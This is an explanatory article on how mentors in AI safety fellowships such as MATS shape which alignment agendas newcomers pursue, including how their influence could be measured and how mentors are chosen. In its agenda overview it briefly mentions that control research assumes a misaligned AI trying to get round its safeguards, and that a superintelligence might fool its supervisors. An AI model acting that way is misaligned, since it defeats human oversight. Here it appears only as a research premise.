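# How Mentors Shape Which Agendas Alignment Researchers Pursue

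## How newcomers enter alignment research through mentors

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, and how to check whether they do. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, small non-profits, universities and a few government institutes. Newcomers now usually enter the field through a research fellowship, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek's 2026 review of about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field. Fellows spend a few months on a project under an established researcher, who usually already has firm views about which questions matter.

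### A field that disagrees about its problem

Those views differ a great deal because alignment researchers do not agree on what the problem is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment". For some, a system is aligned when it reliably does what its users or developers ask of it. Others consider a system's effects on society, and call it misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends such as misinformation or discrimination. The oldest use of the phrase "AI alignment", from around 2016, concerns future systems more capable than people, which are aligned if they do not pursue goals that would lead them to take control away from humans.

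Work that serves one of these aims can harm another. Jha and colleagues give the example of reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. This looks like progress to someone who wants reliable tools or less misinformation, but someone who fears an AI takeover may object because it makes the system more competent without making its aims safer. A more competent system with bad aims can better deceive its overseers.

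Researchers who share the fear of takeover still disagree about what to do about it. They pursue different agendas, which are research directions that each have their own account of the alignment problem, their own methods and their own list of next questions. Arb Research sorts the field's public technical work into agendas every year, and its latest list has about 70. The *Methodology* page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety acknowledges that the category is loose, since what makes something an agenda may be similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are therefore partly groups of people around a senior figure.

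Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes two agendas with nearly opposite assumptions. "Iterative alignment" nudges a language model towards better behaviour by training it on judgements of its output. Those who rely on it assume, among other things, that progress will be fairly smooth, that it will be hard for AI systems to deceive their makers without practice, and that alignment is easier to achieve than the capabilities that would make a system dangerous. Researchers in "control" suppose that an early powerful AI is already misaligned and is trying to get round its safeguards, and they ask how people could still get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. A third agenda, agent foundations, is further from current systems than either. Its researchers look for philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions of agency, optimisation and concepts, hoping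 that plans for aligning a superintelligence can build on them.

Arb Research's team also marked which of thirteen classic alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. On the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page, 29 agendas address the risk that goals learned in training will carry over wrongly to new situations, and 26 address the risk that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors. Only six address the difficulty of building a system that does not resist being switched off or changed. These are the reviewers' best guesses after about two hours' work on each entry, and the list of problems comes from one school of thought. Even so, the agendas differ enough in the problems they address that a newcomer who adopts an agenda also adopts a set of assumptions, often well before being able to judge them.

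### Mentors, fellows and streams

A mentor is an established researcher who supervises a newcomer's project, usually for some months. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the most prolific mentors, pursues an agenda called pragmatic interpretability. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* entry describes the pragmatic version as applying lighter tools to particular safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. About 60 newcomers have worked under Nanda at MATS, one of the largest mentored programmes, which began in late 2021 as ML Alignment Theory Scholars.

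A newcomer in such a programme is called a fellow (or a "scholar" in older MATS documents). Marius Hobbhahn was a fellow who went on to lead Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and to mentor fellows at MATS. MATS quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

Fellows join a stream, which is run by one mentor or by a group of mentors who share an agenda, and who choose their own fellows. Abram Demski runs an agent foundations stream on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Demski looks for philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, and by default meets each fellow individually for one hour a week and the whole group for two. Nanda's fellows and Demski's may share an office while working on problems that have almost nothing in common.

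### From application to extension

The summer 2026 cohort, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, was the largest MATS had planned up to then. About 2,200 people applied, or roughly eighteen for each place, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process (2026). The general application form was open from 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026 and took an hour or two to complete. Applicants used it to choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who advanced then applied to as many streams within their tracks as they liked. MATS staff reviewed applications centrally for the first time in this round, whereas previously each stream had reviewed its own.

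Between late January and March, applicants went through a mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews that depended on the stream. By early April, successful applicants knew they had a place and who their mentor was likely to be. Applying can take a lot of unpaid effort. One applicant to the previous winter's cohort, who described the process in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), spent about 22 hours on MATS, including 13 on questions from particular streams, and received no offer. Applicants therefore have to argue for a place on a mentor's agenda before doing any research on it.

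The main phase ran from June through August, in Berkeley and London. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing, meals and travel. The first task is to settle on a project, and how much say the fellow has depends on the stream. MATS's stream descriptions vary widely on the point:

- The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow.
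- In a stream on AI control, the mentor proposes several projects by default, though fellows may pitch ideas of their own.
- Demski talks through the current state of the research with fellows, hears what interests them, and aims to fix a topic by the second week.
- A coalition of mentors called the "megastream" opens with a pitch session, at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere present projects they would like to see done. Fellows try some out for about a week and state their preferences. From the second week each works on an assigned project, with the person who pitched it as primary mentor and main decision-maker.

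Fellows do choose, then, but mostly among questions that a mentor already cares about.

A fellow then works 40 hours a week on the project, including at least one hour meeting with the mentor, and the two exchange messages between meetings. MATS also employs research managers, separate from the mentors, who meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled work. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway through. At the end they present their results, usually as a poster, at a symposium that other members of the field attend.

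At an hour a week, a fellow gets only twelve hours of a mentor's time over the twelve-week summer, but about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS estimates that extensions make up around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's two milestones. Fellows are supposed to work with much more autonomy during the extension, though they typically continue the line of work they began in the summer, with their mentor still available.

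### Apprenticeship, doctorate and working alone

Researchers trained this way are apprentices who learn by joining a project on a mentor's agenda. The reasoning goes back to the announcement of the second MATS cohort, for summer 2022, by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which then ran the programme. Its organisers thought that alignment was "pre-paradigmatic", or without an agreed framework, and that they should back many agendas so that the failure of one would not mean the failure of all. They also thought that working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn, and that reading alone worked less well for many people. Mentors would also gain a research assistant. The organisers wrote that, for the first few months, they were generally more excited about newcomers working on an established mentor's agenda than on their own.

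A programme can support many agendas while each fellow works closely with only one. SERI's organisers expected fellows to depend on their mentors' agendas only temporarily, since they also wanted fellows to go on to pursue original agendas and mentor others. But they considered mentors' time the limiting resource, so they built a "mentor-centered" programme in which mentors set the selection questions and had wide freedom over the format. The announcement does not explain how a fellow would move from the mentor's agenda to an original one.

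MATS compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors. The two are similar in that doctoral students also tend to start on problems their supervisors give them. But a doctorate lasts several years and often includes early courses and examination by other academics, so a student can drop a first topic and still finish. MATS lasts only ten to twelve weeks, so a fellow who spends a month doubting the mentor's premises has used up a third of the programme.

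Independent researchers, living on savings or a grant, can take up any agenda they like or start a new one, but they tend to lack most of what a programme provides. SERI's organisers listed a lack of contacts, peers to talk to, financial stability and appetite for risk as the ordinary barriers that kept able people out. Hiring is another barrier. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, and reported that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with the candidate directly or having the word of a trusted colleague who had, neither of which is available for someone who has worked alone. Some of the same interviewees thought that three-month projects were often too short to tell truly independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If they are right, a good fellowship project is weak evidence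 that the fellow could also have chosen the question.

### The scale of the system in 2026

By August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni. A new autumn cohort then ran from 28 September to 4 December as part of a move to three fellowships a year. MATS now takes about 300 fellows annually. Its staff decide which mentors to support and how many fellows each one gets, work that MATS compares to grantmaking in a 2026 advertisement for a programme manager.

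Other programmes use the same basic form. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is part-time and remote, and offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. It invites mentors to spend two to ten hours a week advancing their own agendas with the help of newcomers. Mentors typically need no more research experience than a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so fellows can become mentors within a year. AI companies also run programmes. In one project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, fellows studied how a model can pass on a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. OpenAI's pilot fellowship, with its own staff as mentors, runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Other programmes include ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS, GovAI and many more, some of them mainly for policy work.

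Żurek expects research fellowships to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, even though many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical AI safety. On those figures, the fellowships would produce about twice as many graduates in 2026 as the field had full-time workers in 2025.

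Both figures in this comparison are rough. Many graduates did a part-time project and have a job or a degree to go back to. Some are counted twice. Christopher Clay went through more than 600 alumni profiles from nine programmes by hand and found that over 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. The size of the workforce also depends on who is counted. Arb Research counts more than 500 full-time workers in iterative alignment alone because it includes the company teams that train models after their first, general stage. Newcomers still seem likely to outnumber posts, though by how much is unknown.

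The field lacks people to supervise newcomers. Organisations that Teichman interviewed for MATS had money to hire but held back, because each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. They hired people who needed little help and turned away promising ones who needed more. Żurek reaches the same conclusion, but she relies partly on those interviews, so the two do not count as separate findings. She warns that most of her material comes from MATS and a handful of other frequent publishers, and that she had been around the field for only four months when she wrote. MATS raises money to relieve the shortage it describes, but its claim fits what SERI's organisers wrote four years earlier, when the programme was a fraction of its present size and mentors' time was already the limit.

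With mentors this scarce, a newcomer's first agenda depends partly on who has room that season. The same mentor may then endorse an extension of up to a year, put their name on the newcomer's first paper and recommend them to employers. Fellows are free to leave the agenda once the programme ends, and some do. It is much harder to say how often this happens or what they would have worked on in another stream, so it is unclear whether the mentor a newcomer happens to get decides what that person works on for years.

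## Telling a mentor's influence apart from prior preference

A CV can show that someone spent a summer with an interpretability mentor and still does interpretability two years later, but it doesn't show whether the interest came from the mentor. They may have applied to that mentor because they were already interested, and the mentor may have picked them for the same reason.

### One person, two outcomes

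A mentor's influence is a difference between two outcomes for the same person. Call the mentor's agenda A. Then:

influence = (chance of working on A later, if placed with A's mentor) − (chance of working on A later, if not)

Selection is when a mentor and a newcomer chose each other and already agreed before they met. To separate this from the mentor's influence, researchers need to compare the agenda the newcomer pursued with the one they would have pursued without that mentor. They can only observe the first, so they have to estimate the second from other people, and it is hard to find people who are similar enough.

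In a hypothetical cohort of 100 fellows with interpretability mentors, 70 are doing interpretability two years later. If 50 would have done so anyway, the mentors' influence is 20 percentage points and selection accounts for the other 50. If only 10 would have, influence is 60 points and the mentors have redirected most of these careers. If all 70 would have, influence is zero. The published figure would be 70% in every case, so it shows only that influence is at most 70 points.

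This measure also counts only net influence. In the 20-point case, the mentors might have won over 25 fellows who would otherwise have worked on something else, and put off five who arrived keen on interpretability. If a mentor attracts as many people as they put off, their influence by this measure is zero, however much those people's careers changed.

Comparing fellows across streams does not separate a mentor's influence from a fellow's prior preference. Suppose 70 of every 100 fellows with interpretability mentors end up in interpretability, and 50 would have done so without those mentors. The mentors' true influence is then 20 percentage points. If 15 of every 100 fellows with other mentors also end up in interpretability, the gap between the groups is 55 points, nearly three times the true influence. The other 35 points, the difference between 50 and 15, come from who applied to each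 stream.

### Another mentor, another programme or none

"If not" in the definition can mean that the person had another mentor in the same programme, went to another programme, or did no programme at all. People arguing about whether fellowships matter often switch between these meanings.

Comparing the fellowship with no programme combines its effect on whether people enter the field with its effect on what they work on. Suppose that 84 of the 100 fellows stay in alignment research, 70 of them in interpretability. Without any fellowship, 60 would have stayed, 50 of them in interpretability. The measured influence is 20 percentage points, but five in six of those who stay do interpretability either way. The fellowship has brought more people into the field without changing how they are divided among agendas.

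Now suppose the alternative was a control mentor in the same programme. 84 people stay in the field either way, but with the control mentor 50 do interpretability rather than 70. The influence is again 20 points, and it now consists of people who changed agenda because of their mentor.

The comparison with another programme is harder to interpret. An applicant rejected by MATS may find an interpretability mentor through SPAR and do much the same research as planned. A small difference between the agendas pursued in the two programmes could then mean that mentors have little influence, or that they have a lot and similar mentors are easy to find.

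A funder deciding whether a programme should exist needs to know what fellows would have done without it. Staff who divide places among streams need to know what fellows would have done with another mentor. That is also the relevant comparison for judging whether mentors steer the field. Public debate has mostly been about whether fellows would have entered the field at all.

### Applicants who nearly got in

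MATS rejects many applicants who nearly get in. These applicants wanted much the same thing as those who narrowly got in, and reviewers rated them almost as highly. An analyst could compare the two groups' agendas two years later.

The alternative being tested depends on what the applicant missed. Applicants who missed the whole programme may have joined another one or none, so comparing them with those who got in mixes these two alternatives. If applicants narrowly missed an interpretability stream but joined a different stream, the comparison estimates the effect of one mentor relative to another.

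The method assumes that people on either side of the line are alike. The best evidence for this is in Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). Chan, then at the Alignment Research Center, included an exercise by an anonymous senior researcher who had met 60 junior people already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed when they first met, then rated how promising they seemed now. The average change was 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37. Most scores fell between 5 and 8, so a typical change covered almost half of that range. The two people with the highest later ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

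If first impressions are that unreliable, a gap of a few tenths of a point between the last applicant accepted and the first rejected means little. But these ratings come from one person who had only a meeting to go on, whereas programmes also use work tests and references. The rater also guessed the early ratings from memory, and knowing how people turned out probably pulled those guesses towards the later ratings. If so, the real first impressions were even less reliable.

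The ratings also concern ability, but a study of mentors' influence needs applicants who want to work on similar things. A mentor's ranking may reflect both ability and research interests. Chan mentions that an applicant can be lucky or unlucky in writing about a project the reviewer happens to like or dislike. If mentors favour people who share their views, applicants who just get in will already lean further towards the mentor's agenda than those who just miss, and some of the difference attributed to the mentor's influence will be due to selection.

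Rejected applicants can also reach the same mentors by another route. Scott Emmons, who contributed to Chan's post, was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which had earlier rejected Emmons for an internship. If 30 of every 100 near-miss applicants found an interpretability mentor elsewhere who influenced them equally, a true influence of 20 points would appear as 14.

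A regression discontinuity design is a more formal version of the near-miss comparison. Analysts plot the later outcome against the application score, fit separate lines to applicants below and above the cut-off, and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Applicants there have almost the same score, so if nothing else changes at that point, the gap is the effect of admission. Like the simple comparison, the design estimates the effect of a programme compared with another programme or none when the score decides entry. When the score decides which mentor's stream an applicant joins, it estimates the effect of one mentor compared with another.

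This method works best when one score and one cut-off apply to all applicants. MATS mentors each choose their own fellows by their own standards, so an analyst would need every mentor's ranking. A mentor with one or two places may also have no applicant just below the cut-off, because the next applicant can be much weaker.

### Matches that could have gone another way

Matching records also allow a comparison among fellows who rank the same interpretability mentor first. Some get that mentor, and others get a lower choice, perhaps one who works on AI control. All of them wanted the same mentor and got a fellowship, so a later difference in agenda between the two groups estimates the influence of one mentor relative to another.

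Comparing fellows who got their first-choice mentor with those who did not can mislead, because the mentor had a reason for rejecting some of the second group. If those fellows seemed less committed to interpretability, the comparison would credit the mentor with a commitment that the accepted fellows already had. The second group is also small wherever most fellows get their first choice.

Assigning some fellows by coin toss would separate a mentor's influence from prior preference. Staff could do this when two mentors would each gladly take either of two fellows and neither fellow minds which mentor they get. Over enough such pairs, prior preferences balance out, and a lasting difference in agenda must come from having one mentor instead of the other. The result would apply only to fellows without a strong preference, who are presumably the easiest to sway, so it would probably overstate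 the influence on people who arrive with their minds made up.

All of these designs need more people than a cohort supplies. A randomised study needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point influence in the example at the usual 5% significance level, and about 350 in each group for a 10-point influence. With 30 in each group, the margin of error is about 24 points either way, so a true influence of 20 points could easily be measured as zero or 40. Regression discontinuity needs even more people because it depends on those near the cut-off.

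LASR Labs, a small research programme, takes 12 to 16 people at a time. MATS cohorts are much larger, but they have nearly as many mentors as fellows, so each mentor has only a few. Even Nanda's 60 or so fellows, spread over several years, are too few to measure one mentor's influence unless it is very large. A study could pool all the mentors of one agenda across cohorts and programmes, but this would hide differences among them. If a small study found no effect, that would not show that mentors have no influence.

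### What the programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, SPAR, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program, had published about their own results. None had published any comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people assigned at random. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

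MATS was one of the more open programmes. It reported its alumni survey's 46% response rate, though it combined those who thought MATS had "possibly" made a difference with those who thought it "probably" had. The auditor was more struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are the most likely to have entered the field on their own, so a programme that counts their later jobs as its achievement may be measuring how well it selects participants.

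The audit covers only what programmes have made public. The auditor was new to AI safety, had no stake in the programmes, and used AI for the first search before checking every figure against the live page. That check is better at catching wrong figures than missed ones. The auditor acknowledged that these programmes are young and small, and that few of their staff are trained in evaluation. ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and caveats. The assessment has no comparison group yet, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

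The auditor wanted programmes to compare past near-miss applicants with those they admitted. The main measure would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, and the second would be publications. This comparison would show whether programmes bring people into the field. To learn about mentors' influence, someone would also have to record each person's agenda, preferably without knowing who had supervised them.

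Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never shared them publicly. Kidd also questioned the standard, because MATS mainly tries to speed talented people into AI safety careers and deliberately picks the strongest applicants, some of whom would have entered the field eventually. The auditor answered that whether MATS speeds people up can also be tested, by comparing how long admitted and narrowly rejected applicants take to find a first role.

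Another commenter proposed that MATS admit one round by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd objected that AI may reach human level within a few years, and that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers whom MATS regards as its main client, and it cannot make them accept fellows they do not want. MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, also tend to take 6 to 18 months to appear, which Kidd considered a long wait for an answer.

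Kidd's objections to a lottery for places are serious, but they apply much less to looking up past applicants. As the auditor pointed out, doing that makes no cohort worse and requires no mentor to take an unwanted fellow. The programme would need the applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for reusing their scores. The objections also don't rule out tossing a coin between matches that both mentors have already approved.

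Some commenters also worried that near-miss studies leave out the strongest participants, who are well above the cut-off. One, who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes, thought that the best three participants in a group of fifteen often matter more than the other twelve combined. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. Neither had data to settle the question. The worry applies equally to agendas, because an average for people near the cut-off could miss a mentor's effect on the one fellow who goes on to lead a research group.

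### Benchmarks from outside alignment

Researchers in other fields have assigned mentors at random. Eesley and Wang (2017), in *Social influence in career choice*, studied an entrepreneurship class in which some students had an entrepreneur as a mentor and others did not. The mentors were otherwise similar in age, education and work experience, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that collects such trials. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to take up entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents were not entrepreneurs. More of them joined young companies, but the mentors had no effect on whether students founded their own.

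The study directly compares one kind of mentor with another and shows that a fairly brief relationship can change a career. The mentors had less effect on students who had grown up with entrepreneurs, which suggests that alignment mentors may also have less influence on newcomers who already know an agenda well.

*Exposure to Academic Fields and College Major Choice*, by Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr, is the nearest benchmark for the size of an effect on choice of subject. First-year students at a Swiss university took largely the same courses, but each wrote a long research paper in business, economics or law. Too many wanted business, so the university assigned the field by a rule unrelated to the students' characteristics, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Does Exposure to Economics Bring New Majors to the Field?* Writing the paper in economics raised the chance of majoring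 in economics by 2.7 percentage points.

A fellowship is full-time and comes with a mentor who can recommend the fellow for jobs, so its influence could well be larger. If the effect were only 2.7 percentage points, nobody could detect it with present numbers, because telling 70% from 67.3% takes about 4,600 people in each group. Each group would be about fifteen times the size of MATS's yearly intake.

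In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) offer a way to look for influence without random assignment, which they applied to biomedical scientists and their advisers. They observe that people choose each other for a few traits that matter to the work, and encounter the other person's remaining interests and attitudes by accident. Agreement on the accidental traits is therefore better evidence of influence than agreement on the traits that brought a pair together, which may reflect selection.

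A shared interest in an agenda usually brings an alignment fellow and mentor together, so the mentor's influence is hardest to see in the fellow's choice of agenda. A fellow is less likely to have chosen an interpretability mentor for the mentor's opinion on working at an AI company. If mentors on the same agenda disagreed about this, and their fellows each came to share their own mentor's opinion, selection would be a weaker explanation for the agreement.

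## Which agendas have mentors and who chooses them

A newcomer can only join an agenda that has a mentor, and other people decide which agendas have one. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS staff pick the mentors first and then admit fellows who meet the mentors' criteria, because the staff think mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. SPAR decides even more in advance by offering newcomers a list of projects that its mentors have already written up. Anyone who wants to pursue an agenda that no mentor offers has to look elsewhere or work alone.

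### The chain of trust

For the winter 2024-25 cohort, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. Together they asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have about 80 places. *MATS mentor selection*, by Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd, describes how staff decided. Staff were not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they relied on a "chain of trust". They chose advisers, the advisers helped choose mentors, the mentors chose fellows, and the fellows often chose their own projects, with staff overseeing every step.

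They began with a list of about 100 possible advisers, cut it to about 30 and invited them all. Only 12 were available, so the make-up of the panel depended partly on who had time. The advisers came from non-profits, company safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmakers, and most worked in more than one field:

- Six worked on control or red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.
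- Six worked on interpretability.
- Five worked on evaluations or demonstrations of alignment, and three of those also tested for dangerous capabilities.
- Five worked on governance, national security or information security.
- Three worked on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors.
- Three worked on cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations. Only one of them worked on agent foundations.

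The advisers scored mentor applicants from 1 to 10. They could also suggest how many fellows an applicant should have, state their confidence and declare conflicts of interest. Most advisers focused on applicants in their own areas. The median applicant had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three.

Staff then looked mainly at the average scores, allowing for confidence and conflicts. They usually accepted anyone who scored 7 or more. They also accepted some applicants who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because they suspected that their panel was biased. They paid special attention to advisers who specialised in neglected areas when considering those areas.

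Staff set the cut-offs partly to end up with about 80 fellows, so the cut-offs were not a fixed standard of quality. One reviewer can also easily decide a close case, because a score two points lower than a colleague would have given lowers the average of four scores by half a point.

Staff set the number of fellows for each mentor using the advisers' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from research managers and past fellows. They then accepted one person who came forward after the list should have been final, because that person was very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so staff gave places to other mentors and brought in more mentors from a waiting list. The cohort ended up with 77 fellows.

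Newcomers have a say only after the mentors have been chosen. MATS currently asks applicants to rank streams and asks mentors to rank applicants, then matches them using both rankings. An applicant's ranking can affect which mentor they get, but it can't add to the agendas on offer.

MATS published the winter 2024-25 counts by track:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
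|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |

The track counts add up to 86 applicants, one fewer than the 87 MATS gives elsewhere. "Agency" covers cooperative AI, agent foundations, value learning and shard theory (an account of how training gives an agent its values).

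Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. It still had the second-largest group of fellows, because its seven mentors averaged 2.6 fellows each, compared with 1.7 in agency and 1.3 in governance.

More people have applied to mentor since then, though the share accepted did not fall straight away. For summer 2025, 115 people applied, and a reader counted 55 mentors on MATS's website, or just under half.

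### The move away from interpretability

A year earlier, MATS had no panel of advisers, and its executives chose the mentors themselves. They asked how much an agenda could reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it was worth exploring in case the field needed a new paradigm. They also considered what a mentor would do without MATS, since someone with a steady supply of PhD students might gain little from a few more junior researchers.

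Funders also had some influence. Cohort size depended on how much money MATS raised, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

As a result, interpretability dominated the cohort. It featured in 52% of the presentations at the end of winter 2023-24 and took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, featured in 37% of the talks. Rocket and colleagues thought this was too much and planned to reduce its share in favour of evaluations, scalable oversight and control, support more governance mentors, and set up the advisory board.

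They had already recognised that MATS was big enough to shift the field by accident. They estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, and a MATS cohort had about 60 fellows.

The mix of agendas at MATS changed within a year. In the comments on the retrospective, MATS reported that 44% of the winter 2023-24 fellows had worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control. A year later, the figures were 23% and 31%. MATS may have defined the categories slightly differently in the two years, but that probably doesn't explain why interpretability's share fell by about half. Interpretability still attracted more would-be mentors than any other track, but MATS had decided to support less of it, so newcomers who applied in 2024 chose from a different list of mentors.

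Adding an agenda was harder. A commenter who worked in AI policy argued that a cohort's research interests depend on the programme's mentors and admissions process, so MATS could have had many more governance fellows if it had wanted them. MATS replied that it had been trying to recruit governance mentors. It had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, but only one was interested. Before the summer and winter programmes of 2024, it contacted 25 and received replies from seven potential mentors. MATS thought that other fellowships were already using many of the available people, and that some policy researchers might not want to be publicly associated with the alignment community.

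By winter 2024-25 there were 15 governance applicants, so the recruiting may have eventually worked. Staff can shrink an agenda in one round by turning mentors down, but they can expand it only if researchers are willing to teach it.

### What the 2026 cohorts offered

Most MATS places in summer 2026 were for experimental work on current AI models. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had selected the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and 6 compute infrastructure. Applicants could select several tracks.

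The empirical track is a broad one. MATS defines it by its methods, which are machine-learning experiments, and it contains many agendas. In *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of the same review of summer 2026 admissions, MATS sorted 34 of its streams by subject:

| Subject | Streams | People who applied to at least one | People ranked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 |
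| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | 1 | 178 | 4 |

The Team Shard stream worked on both interpretability and oversight, so it appears twice. The table excludes three streams that dropped out and the stream run by Neel Nanda, who selects fellows separately. Including Nanda's stream would make interpretability look somewhat larger.

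The three main subjects attracted similar numbers of applicants, although control and oversight had 13 streams and interpretability had 8. This suggests that interpretability didn't have fewer streams because too few newcomers were interested. People could apply to as many streams as they liked, so the totals don't show which subject they preferred.

In autumn 2026 MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations and building the field. Its list for the winter 2027 cohort, in *Find your fit in AI safety research*, has about 62 different streams, many of them in more than one track. The empirical track has 37 streams, policy and governance has 12, biosecurity 9, strategy and forecasting 7, founding and field-building 7, theory 6 and systems security 4.

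Four of the six theory streams are also in the empirical track. The other two belong to Richard Ngo and to the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. The newest tracks have broadened the programme, but largely by adding policy, biology and entrepreneurship. Someone drawn to the mathematics of agency still has few mentors to choose from, and this shortage is part of the decline of agent foundations.

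### Whether advisers favour their own kind of work

People usually work on an agenda because they think it is promising, so they may well rate others who work on it highly. If so, an applicant's chances depend a lot on who is on the review panel. In winter 2024-25, a control researcher applying to mentor could have had several reviewers who worked on control, but an agent foundations researcher could have had at most one from their own field. Nearly every applicant had at least three reviewers, so the others must have worked in different fields.

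Suppose three control researchers each give a control applicant a score of 8. An agent foundations applicant also gets 8 from the specialist, but 5 from each of two outsiders who doubt the whole approach, for an average of 6. Specialists rated both applicants equally, but only the control applicant is sure of a place. The agent foundations applicant needs MATS to make an exception.

MATS's allowances for research diversity and for specialists' opinions were meant to deal with cases like this. They also make the outcome depend more on the judgement of MATS staff, who decide which areas count as neglected and which applicants with middling scores get in.

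The acceptance rates don't show whether advisers were biased. Six advisers worked on control and six on interpretability, yet oversight and control applicants got in at twice the rate of interpretability applicants. That gap seems to count against simple favouritism, but MATS had already said that it wanted more control and less interpretability, so its preferences may have hidden any bias among the advisers. A proper test would compare how advisers inside and outside a field scored the same applicants, but outsiders can't run it because MATS treats individual ratings as confidential.

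At first MATS also kept the advisers' names secret, and published only how many worked in each field or type of organisation. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, objected that these statistics were of very little use, because a reader who knows that an adviser is interested in control, or has worked at a big AI company, still can't tell whether to trust that person's judgement. He thought MATS should be more specific about its criteria or, better, name the advisers, which would create "concrete points of accountability".

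MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisers without their consent, and that advisers could be honest without fear of reprisals if they were anonymous. It compared the system to journal peer review, where reviewers are anonymous and readers rely on the editors. MATS's own staff and main funders filled the role of editors.

Habryka agreed that there was a trade-off but doubted the comparison with anonymous peer review, which is fairly recent and, in Habryka's view, has a poor record. MATS could let advisers choose whether to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had done with the people who recommend its grants. Only a minority had agreed, but Habryka still found that useful.

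MATS later did much as Habryka had suggested and named ten of the twelve advisers: Neel Nanda, Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond, Michael Aird and Alex Lawsen. The other two asked to remain anonymous.

At least half of the ten advisors on the first panel have also been mentors at MATS. Nanda and Sharkey had streams in winter 2023-24, and Hobbhahn has had one since. MATS names Perez and Shlegeris as examples of people who pitched projects to fellows in the summer 2026 megastream. The ten advised again for summer 2025, along with five new people. Two of the new advisors, Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, work on cooperative AI, which the first panel had covered little, and both had also been mentors.

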